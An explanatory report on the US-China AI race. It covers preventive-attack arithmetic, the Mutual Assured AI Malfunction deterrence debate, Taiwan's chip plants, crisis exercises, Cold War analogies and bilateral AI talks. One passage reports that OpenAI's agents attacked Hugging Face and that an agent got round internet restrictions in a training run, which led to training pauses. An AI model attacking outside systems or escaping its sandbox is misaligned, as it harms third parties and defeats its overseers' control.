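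Rendall and colleagues also question whether the United States would use its lead for safety. They doubt that it could reach superintelligence without provoking China into war, and they find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligent AI would do what people intend. The assumption that the lead would go to safety is the weakest point in Aschenbrenner's argument. In the model, the leader always uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing from using it any other way. In practice, a government could use its lead to build weapons, or a company could use it to gain customers.

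The argument about safety research is stronger, but it justifies continuing to build and study advanced models, not rushing to the next one before anyone understands the last. Countries can also make a race safer without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries likewise share methods for controlling AI, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Some of these methods could help a rival build more capable AI, so a government would have to choose which to share.

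### Calls for speed and restraint in 2026

American politicians and companies regularly cite China as a reason not to regulate AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters said the United States could lose to China without it. The same year OpenAI warned the government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

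The argument came up again in September 2026, when Democrats in Congress wanted to delay a recess to pass AI safeguards. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that if Congress rushed, the United States "will lose the race to China", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. Representative Kat Cammack said Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*.

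This fits the models' predictions for a leader that fears a close rival, but it doesn't prove that fear of China is the cause. Abiri argues that the belief survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who want a simple story. A company that wanted fewer rules would talk about China whether or not it was worried. Abiri also disputes the assumption that rules slow developers down, and says companies report that well-designed rules help them. If he is right, the trade-off between safety and speed is less severe than Armstrong and colleagues assume, at least for some precautions.

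China's government has also refused to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees a slowdown as an American attempt to secure technological dominance. Kyle Chan adds in The Week that Chinese leaders don't see AI as an existential threat to humanity. Chinese companies have too little computing power to expect their systems to start improving themselves soon, and Beijing worries more that AI could help a mass movement overthrow the Communist Party. If American leaders came to believe the risk of disaster was high, they might therefore prefer mutual restraint, while Chinese leaders who thought it low would still prefer to race.

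The leading American companies showed more restraint than either government, at least for a time. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got round the internet restrictions in another training run, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

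These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop, since both companies had strong rivals at the time. But the pauses followed accidents, and each covered only part of a company's work. Both companies had released new models by early December. Nobody knows whether either company would have paused with a Chinese competitor a week behind it. The pauses are also weak evidence of how governments would act, since governments have armies and rivals to think about as well as customers.

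The heads of both companies also called for slower development in September. Amodei wanted democracies to "pace" their progress while keeping their "AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". The Associated Press reports that he supported continued limits on China's chip purchases. Like Aschenbrenner, he wanted a healthy lead, but he clearly promised to use it for safety. China's foreign ministry responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the governance of AI. Amodei's plan could therefore increase both the lead and the enmity, and nobody can yet tell which effect would be larger.

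The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) observes that neither country trusts the other's motives or wants to slow down. That supports a weaker version of the fourth premise. Both governments have decided to keep going, but neither has tested whether it could safely slow down, for example by offering a limit the other could check. Trump's refusal especially looks like a choice, because the American lead gave him more room to slow down than a country in second place would have.

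Some useful steps don't depend on trust. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, suggests that the two countries share good cybersecurity practices and work together to keep AI away from terrorists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Such measures could make an accident less likely, but they would not stop either government from giving its best models to its armed forces.

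## Sabotage, preventive attack and deterrence

A government that expects its rival to build AGI first can race, negotiate or try to stop the rival's project by force. Using force would be a preventive attack, which a state launches because it expects to be much weaker later, even if the rival has no immediate plan to attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. The United States and China would have to weigh that fear against the risk of nuclear retaliation.

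### When an attack would pay

A self-interested government would attack only if the loss it expected to avoid was greater than the cost of war. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project, left alone, would allow it to dominate the attacker, and *L* the attacker's loss if that happened. Let *q* be the chance that an attack would stop the project, and *C* the expected cost of the war. Attacking pays if

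p × q × L > C.

Suppose, for illustration, that domination would mean a loss of 100 for the state, that the state sees a 30% chance of it, and that an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project. The attack would reduce the state's expected loss by 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. The state would be better off attacking if the rival could respond only with a conventional war that meant a loss of 10.

Nuclear retaliation adds a second term to the cost. If *r* is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war and *N* is the loss from such a war, then

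C = 10 + r × N.

With *N* at 200, a 5% chance of nuclear war doubles the expected loss from attacking to 20, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Any chance above 2.5% would deter an attack. But if spies report that the rival's AI has begun to improve itself without human help, and the government raises *p* to 80%, the attack would prevent an expected loss of 40. The government might then accept up to a 15% chance of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues also think an attack would be most likely if a rapid cycle of self-improvement were clearly under way. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

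*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar formula for a first strike against a nuclear power. If the strike has a chance π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, failure brings destruction *D*, and *I* is an upfront cost, the prize must be worth at least

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before it is worth risking one. The paper argues that this restraint is missing from a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and need not fear retaliation. That argument assumes AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, which is doubtful. Even if it could, a state that attacked a data centre before anyone had AGI would still face the other side's nuclear missiles.

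Governments would act on their own estimates of *p*, which could be badly wrong. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage takes nearly the opposite view because he thinks haste leads developers to neglect safety and security.

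Burdette and Demelash's RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the variables that could tempt a state to attack. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's summary in *Import AI 430* (2025), they conclude that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because warning officials about AGI could help them prepare for it but could also persuade them that a rival's project is worth attacking.

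The leading state might attack too. A RAND paper summarised in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* considers what a state would do if it built AGI first and then faced a challenge to its new dominance.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a way to turn these temptations into a system of deterrence. Wang had told Trump two months earlier that America must win the AI war, but the paper argues that no great power would stand by while another won it.

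*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under this system, China would threaten to disable any US project that could give the United States lasting control over China, first by covert sabotage, then if necessary by open cyberattacks or physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally by wider hostilities. The United States would make the same threat against any similar Chinese project. If both believed the threats, neither would bid for dominance, and each would have a reason to negotiate limits that the other could check.

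For this to work, at least five conditions have to hold:

1. Each state can see enough of the other's project to judge the danger.
2. Both understand which step would provoke an attack, known as the red line.
3. An attack would stop the project or delay it for a long time.
4. Each state believes the other would carry out its threat.
5. The attack would not grow into a general war.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, applies a similar checklist in *Refining MAIM* (2025), though he writes for himself and not for the institute. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja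 reply to both articles and to a RAND commentary.

### Seeing the project and agreeing on a red line

No instrument can show a foreign government how capable a new model is, whereas radar can detect incoming missiles. Abecassis notes that even developers struggle to predict a model's abilities, which can improve after training. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might hide its data centres or spread training across many sites.

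Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and produce too much heat to hide easily underground, and that most laboratories have remarkably lax security. They are probably right that China could find the main American sites and learn a good deal about the work there, but it would be harder for China to understand what the work means. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. They could therefore misjudge an American project even with good intelligence about it.

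Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of attack to give states leverage to demand them. Abecassis objects that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a step it can't detect, but it needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it detect the step. It could threaten something unrelated to the suspect project instead, but that would look like blackmail.

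Hendrycks's main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. Abecassis thinks this red line comes too late. If the recursion moved very quickly, a rival might have no time to notice it and respond. If it came gradually, with AI doing slightly more of the research each month, no single month would seem to justify an attack. He compares this to salami slicing, in which a state takes what it wants in pieces too small to fight over.

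According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, for example, and no rival has tested exactly where that line lies. However, vagueness is a smaller problem for deterrence when both sides can recognise a serious violation. Everyone would notice a cyberattack that cut off the electricity in several American cities, but outsiders might not notice when a laboratory's researchers stopped checking their AI's work.

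Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack anyone who builds "AGI" would be too vague to influence a rival. A government that wanted to deter AGI would have to name a more specific trigger. Abecassis suggests setting it much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could check this more easily, but both countries would have to give up useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

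### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis expects sabotage to slow an AI project without ending it. A developer whose training run fails can usually return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges within its reach, and AI hardware is more varied than those centrifuges and belongs to several companies. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could also rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere.

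Delay might still help the attacker a great deal if it gave the attacker time to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja think that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take significant time and effort and make its developer much less competitive. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending MAIM suggested that stealing a model's weights could count as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states.

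Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different problem in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that gives in to the threat of attack loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose in the attack itself. If success would be worth 100 and sabotage would work 90% of the time, then, leaving aside the cost of building the project, giving in is worth 0 and continuing is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, minus 0.9 times any other damage a successful attack would do. The state would keep going unless that damage were worth more than about 11.

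Deterrence theorists call a threat to make an action fail "denial" and a threat to respond with harm that outweighs the action's benefits "punishment". If denial alone isn't enough, the threatening state has to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis considers this much more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if a state kept going. The state would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and it might choose a safer method than a full intelligence recursion. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn how determined it was. These benefits are real, but they would only slow a race, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* promised to deter bids for dominance altogether.

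### Credible threats and the risk of escalation

Companies train AI models openly and legally. Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over such an apparently harmless activity. Washington might also dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

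Hendrycks and Khoja argue that norms can change once governments understand a danger. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so attacks on its programme are poor evidence that either superpower would attack the other's AI projects.

The state that owns a threatened project can use the same defence against MAIM by deterring the attack. Wildeford and Delaney point to the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only threat left, because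 the quieter steps that might have settled the dispute would no longer work.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on a sequence of increasingly serious responses, so that early sabotage serves as a warning and leaves time to negotiate. This could work if the target knew who had attacked it and why, but covert sabotage often hides both and could look like an accident or a criminal attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because a developer may hold back if it expects sabotage from anyone. That is plausible for deterrence, but a government can't make concessions to an attacker it can't identify.

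Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the pursuit of superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM. Their argument is only partly convincing. The temptation may well exist without MAIM, but a government that announced sabotage as its policy would also prepare plans, train units and tie its reputation to carrying out the threat.

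### A narrower claim, and its odds

By September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja were defending a more modest version of MAIM. They described the comparison with mutual assured destruction as a teaching device and said that MAIM relies on pre-emption, not retaliation. It was meant to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states could build a more stable, verifiable system. This version answers several of Wildeford and Delaney's objections but gives up much of the reassurance that the comparison with nuclear deterrence provided.

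Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the advice that they should. He divides the prediction into three steps and gives his own probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
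| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Together they give

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

These are one analyst's judgements. The last two affect each other, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. But even 25% would be a very high chance of a confrontation between nuclear powers.

Delaney does not settle on a recommendation because reasonable people disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe, and how good a future shared with China would be. Someone who thinks a fast American project would probably kill everyone could accept a serious risk of war to slow it down, while someone who expects the project to be safe would not.

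Several RAND researchers prefer to make attacks less attractive. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes strengthening the network of companies, facilities and suppliers behind AI so that it can survive an attack. Resilience lowers *q* in the inequality, which makes attacking less worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja would rather keep large AI projects vulnerable, because a state that could fully protect its project would have less reason to accept limits.

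### Taiwan's chip plants

China could slow American AI without attacking the United States by blockading Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC supplies almost all leading AI chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block the supply chain for the best hardware for months or years. If AI computing power keeps growing at the rate Stanford HAI estimates, a blockade that cut American companies off from new chips for a year would leave them with less than a third of the computing power they would otherwise have had. Their existing data centres would keep running, though, so a blockade would be a poor way to stop a project that was only weeks from success.

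American export controls may have made this option less harmful to China, since a country that can't buy the best chips loses less AI capacity when production stops. China would still risk war with the United States and enormous damage to its own trade. Capturing the plants would probably not give China a working supply of chips either, because the plants depend on foreign machines and skilled engineers.

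The same dependence gives Washington a reason to defend Taiwan more firmly. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait becomes a war. Delaney thinks a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would, in turn, make attacks on AI facilities in the United States seem less outlandish to Chinese leaders.

Abecassis uses Taiwan as an example of ordinary deterrence. The United States does not say exactly how it would respond to an invasion, but both governments would recognise an invasion when it began. That shared recognition could disappear if AGI became the reason for a war over Taiwan. China might blockade the island because of something it believed was happening inside an American laboratory, and Washington might not know what had provoked the blockade.

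### What crisis exercises have found

Nobody can observe a real AGI crisis yet, so some researchers use tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and other organisations. Abecassis describes two, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed down, but Abecassis had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development altogether.

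He admits that the sample is small. The result also depends on how much damage the organisers decide each attack does. The exercises are better evidence that players readily turn to covert sabotage than that sabotage would fail.

Philip Root's RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses mathematical games and reaches a similar result, with mutual sabotage as the dominant outcome. Root then adds pre-emptive strikes to the games, along with dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI and loss of control over it. The shared dangers can give the countries reasons to cooperate. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because both rely on assumptions about what sabotage can achieve and how much leaders fear losing.

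In October 2025 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, held a public panel with its wargaming group on how the AI race might affect future US-China crises. The experts discussed how AI could both escalate and calm a conflict. A panel can identify plausible scenarios, but its speakers don't have to make decisions under pressure.

In August 2026, CNAS recommended that the American government run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The most useful phase to simulate would probably be the one in which CNAS describes one state as being on the cusp of AGI, since an attack after that might come too late. CNAS warns that the phases could blur together, so a realistic exercise would leave the American players unsure how close China was to AGI and give them some incorrect intelligence.

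The exercise could prevent a rash decision by showing officials how little they would know. It could also alarm Beijing, which might mistake the rehearsal for a plan. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China, which Washington could use to explain the exercise, though Beijing might not believe it.

### Whether a military project is a likelier target

Moving an AGI project under military control would give a rival more reasons both to attack it and to hold back. Guards, secrecy and better computer security would make an attack less likely to succeed. An attack on a military site could also provoke a stronger response than an attack on a company. But a rival would have more reason to fear a project run by an enemy's armed forces, and would find it easier to justify attacking one.

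The earlier example shows how these effects can cancel out. With no risk of nuclear war, the attack spared the rival an expected loss of 15 but caused it a loss of 10. If military protection cut the chance of success from 50% to 20%, the loss prevented would fall to 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, and the attack would no longer be worthwhile. But if the rival took the new protection as a sign of a bid for dominance and doubled its estimate of *p* to 60%, the loss prevented would rise to 12, and the attack would be worthwhile again. Protection therefore works best if the rival understands its purpose, which is difficult when the project is secret.

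A company that sells tailored models to the Pentagon, as OpenAI and Google do, probably adds little to this danger, because China already assumes that the American armed forces use AI. A secret project run chiefly for military supremacy would add much more. But a purely commercial laboratory would not be safe either, because it would cross the red line that Hendrycks proposes if it began an intelligence recursion.

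Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places, away from important military and civilian sites, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Attacking a data centre that ran military command systems alongside AI research would be especially dangerous, since the victim might think its rival was trying to disable its armed forces.

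Sabotage could also cause the militarisation that the attacker feared. A company can improve its security, but it can't shoot down missiles or threaten to retaliate. Delaney expects the American government to take a more active part in AI if China attacks American projects. A private laboratory could then come under military protection, and its owners would find it much harder to refuse military direction.

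## How far the rivalry resembles the Cold War

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compared their deterrence proposal to mutual assured destruction, though Hendrycks later played down the comparison. Other ideas about AI, such as arms control and warnings about a "gap" with China, also come from the Cold War. The value of these ideas depends on how closely the US-China rivalry resembles the one between the US and the Soviet Union.

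### Six features to check

The Cold War lasted from about 1947 to 1991 and had at least six features that can be checked against the present:

| Feature | In the Cold War |
|---|---|
| Two dominant powers | The United States and the Soviet Union were far stronger militarily than anyone else |
| Rival ideologies and blocs | Capitalist democracy and NATO against communism and the Warsaw Pact |
| Separate economies | The two countries traded very little |
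| An arms race | Together they had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s |
| Inflated estimates of the enemy | Americans feared gaps in bombers and missiles that did not exist |
| Negotiated limits | A hotline from 1963 and limits on missiles from 1972 |

Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer applied the term "cold war" to AI in a 2018 Wired article, *The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All*. In *The New Cold War* (2021), the historians Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis saw the wider US-China contest as a cold war in the general sense of a long international rivalry, but not as a repeat of the struggle between the United States and the Soviet Union. The political scientist Thomas Christensen rejected the term in *There Will Not Be a New Cold War* (2021). He found no global ideological struggle, no division into separate economic blocs and no opposing alliance systems.

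An opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns Washington against "refighting the Cold War". It argues that AI is not something a country either has or lacks, so no country gains a lasting advantage by crossing a single threshold. Yet it recommends the Cold War arms control agreements with the Soviet Union as a precedent.

Chinese officials regularly condemn "Cold War mentality", but they too have borrowed Cold War vocabulary. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wants a relationship of "strategic stability" with the United States. Nuclear strategists use that phrase for a situation where neither side would gain by striking first. Xi uses it much more loosely, for a relationship that covers trade, drug control and online fraud.

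### Powers, ideologies and blocs

As in the Cold War, two countries dominate the rivalry. No third country has developers that can match the leading American and Chinese ones. China is also a stronger economic rival than the Soviet Union was. The Soviet economy probably never grew much beyond half the size of the American one. China's is about two-thirds the size of the American economy at market exchange rates, and larger than it after adjusting for price differences.

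The rivalry resembles the Cold War less in its ideology. The Soviet Union supported communist parties and revolutions around the world, while China does much less to export its political system. But Americans often describe the AI rivalry in ideological terms, as Dario Amodei did when he called for a lead over "autocracies".

Most European countries belonged to NATO or the Warsaw Pact by 1955, but the world has not divided into two AI blocs. The United States still has its allies, but China has no comparable alliance, and many countries buy technology from both. Even the United States and the European Union coordinate only loosely on China. The Egyptian news site Elbalad reports that they held the eighth meeting of their dialogue on China more than two years after the previous one.

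### Trade and shared supply chains

Trade between the United States and the Soviet Union peaked at about $4.5 billion in 1979, or roughly 1% of American goods trade. American goods trade with China was about $580 billion in 2024, or roughly 11% of the total, before the tariffs of 2025 reduced it sharply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the American aim is to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

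The chip controls have a Cold War precedent in CoCom, a committee that the United States and its allies used from 1949 to 1994 to keep sensitive technology from communist countries. CoCom's controls were also evaded. In the 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. But CoCom members did not depend on Soviet factories, whereas American manufacturers need Chinese minerals, and both the United States and China need TSMC.

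Each government can therefore use trade to hurt the other without force, an option Cold War leaders rarely had, and each has a reason to hold back. On 24 November, eight days after Washington announced its rule on rented chips, Beijing extended a pause in its export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that a Chinese airline then agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. A researcher at China's commerce ministry told the newspaper that Beijing was being patient but still had "many options".

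### Private developers and published models

Private companies also built American missiles in the Cold War, but the government was usually their only customer and decided what they made. The leading AI developers get most of their money from outside the government, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon. A president who negotiates over AI may therefore have to promise things that only companies can deliver, and may need a new law to make those companies cooperate.

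Openly published models are even further from Cold War practice, since neither superpower published its warhead designs. The Cipher Brief counts more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 models that other developers have derived from them. Negotiators can't limit the number of copies as they once limited missiles, because copying a file is almost free and satellites can't detect it.

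Published models also make it easier to judge a rival's capabilities. In the 1950s the CIA had to guess how many missiles the Soviet Union had, whereas today AISI can download a Chinese model and test it. Such tests give a good picture of what Chinese companies release, but they reveal little about unreleased systems or the government's intentions.

### Whether military AI is an arms race

Most definitions of an arms race require two rivals to expand their forces or military spending unusually fast in response to each other. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that military AI did not meet this standard. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, or 0.7% of its budget. He also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon that states can count and stockpile. He worried more that armed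 forces would rush unsafe systems into service because they feared falling behind.

His point about money has weakened since then. If the Pentagon's whole budget were $1 trillion, its $74 billion request for drones and defences against them would come to

74 / 1,000 ≈ 7%.

The two percentages measure different things, because much of the $74 billion would pay for airframes, motors and explosives. Still, the planned tripling of spending on autonomous warfare is unusually fast growth.

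The United States and China may not be responding mainly to each other. The PLA wants AI to counter American ships and satellites, and American officials cite China in their budget requests, but the wars in Ukraine and Iran have also persuaded armies around the world to buy drones. An arms race in autonomous weapons now seems plausible, but it would not be an arms race in AGI, since neither government is known to fund AGI as a weapon.

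### The German atomic bomb

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl warn in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that the United States has previously raced against rivals that were hardly competing. They apply this history to claims about AI and other new technologies.

One example is the atomic bomb. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But early in 1942 the German army concluded a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. Historians estimate that Germany spent about 8 million Reichsmarks (then roughly $2 million) on the project, while the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without having built a working reactor.

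The Allies began their atomic bomb project without knowing how far Germany was from building a bomb. In November 1944 a scientific intelligence mission led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project no longer depended on fear of a German bomb, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

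### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Two more false alarms followed in the 1950s. According to later accounts, the Soviet air force flew the same Bison bombers past Western observers twice at a 1955 air display to make its fleet look larger. American analysts also assumed that Soviet factories would build as many bombers as they could. Some projections reached 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but the Soviet Union had fewer than 200. Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, helped expose the mistake. The United States had already sped up B-52 production, and it eventually built 744.

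The missile gap came next. After the launch of Sputnik, American intelligence agencies estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. In September 1961, new satellite photographs led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true figure was about four.

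| Feared lead | American fear | What the rival had |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | A bomb before the Allies had one | No working reactor in 1945 |
| Soviet bombers | Up to 800 heavy bombers by 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Soviet missiles | Up to 500 by 1961–62 | About four in 1961, a few dozen in late 1962 |

Analysts made a similar mistake about both Soviet weapons. They estimated what Soviet factories could produce and treated that capacity as a forecast of what the government would order. An analyst who concludes from China's supply of engineers, power stations and chips that it is racing to build AGI would make the same mistake.

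Organisations also tended to believe the figures that suited them. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the army and navy, which competed with it for funding. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear plans, recalled that in 1961 the head of Strategic Air Command believed the Soviet Union had 1,000 missiles. American AI companies that want permits and fewer rules have a similar reason to describe China as close behind.

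Correcting the estimate did not stop the race. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after officials knew the country was ahead. In October 1961 the Pentagon's second-ranking official publicly described the American lead, which showed that Khrushchev's boasts were false. A year later Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he was trying to protect Cuba and how much he was trying to make up for his shortage of long-range missiles. If the shortage was an important motive, an American campaign to advertise its lead in AI could also push China to take greater risks.

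The United States also underestimated the Soviet Union at times. The CIA expected the first Soviet atomic bomb four years later than it came. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, found in 1974 that most of the Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s had been too low. The false gaps are a good reason to ask for evidence when someone claims that China is racing to AGI, but they don't show that the claim is false.

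### A rival that did cheat

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of trusting a rival without checking. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union hid much of the programme's expansion behind Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to make vaccines and other medical products. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

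The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The West learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

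Inflated estimates may also have encouraged the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme. Some Soviet officials believed that the United States had secretly kept its own biological weapons after Nixon gave them up in 1969. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later reported that American double agents had fed Moscow false information to that effect, as part of an operation meant to waste Soviet money.

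The purpose of an AGI project's data centres would be easier to disguise than that of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, although the data centres themselves would be harder to hide. Biopreparat's factories had a civilian explanation for their fermentation tanks, but an AI company has a more plausible one for its chips.

### Talks on AI from Geneva to Washington

Cold War leaders took a long time to negotiate limits. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they could exchange messages. In 1971 they agreed to warn each other of accidents that might involve a nuclear explosion. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet atomic test.

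American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November that year, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not legally binding, had no means of verification, and did not cover any of the decisions that come before a launch, such as whether an attack is really under way. But it addressed a specific decision, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

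The talks resumed under Trump at the Beijing summit of May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep the strongest models from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Another possible explanation is that both governments would suffer if such a group used AI to attack a power grid. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) thought the talks could also benefit Washington by revealing something about China's progress and weaknesses.

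Trade officials have done most of the negotiating. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on the AI discussions. China's commerce ministry described them as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury and trade officials can bargain over chips, but they don't command armed forces. By contrast, naval officers helped negotiate the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships.

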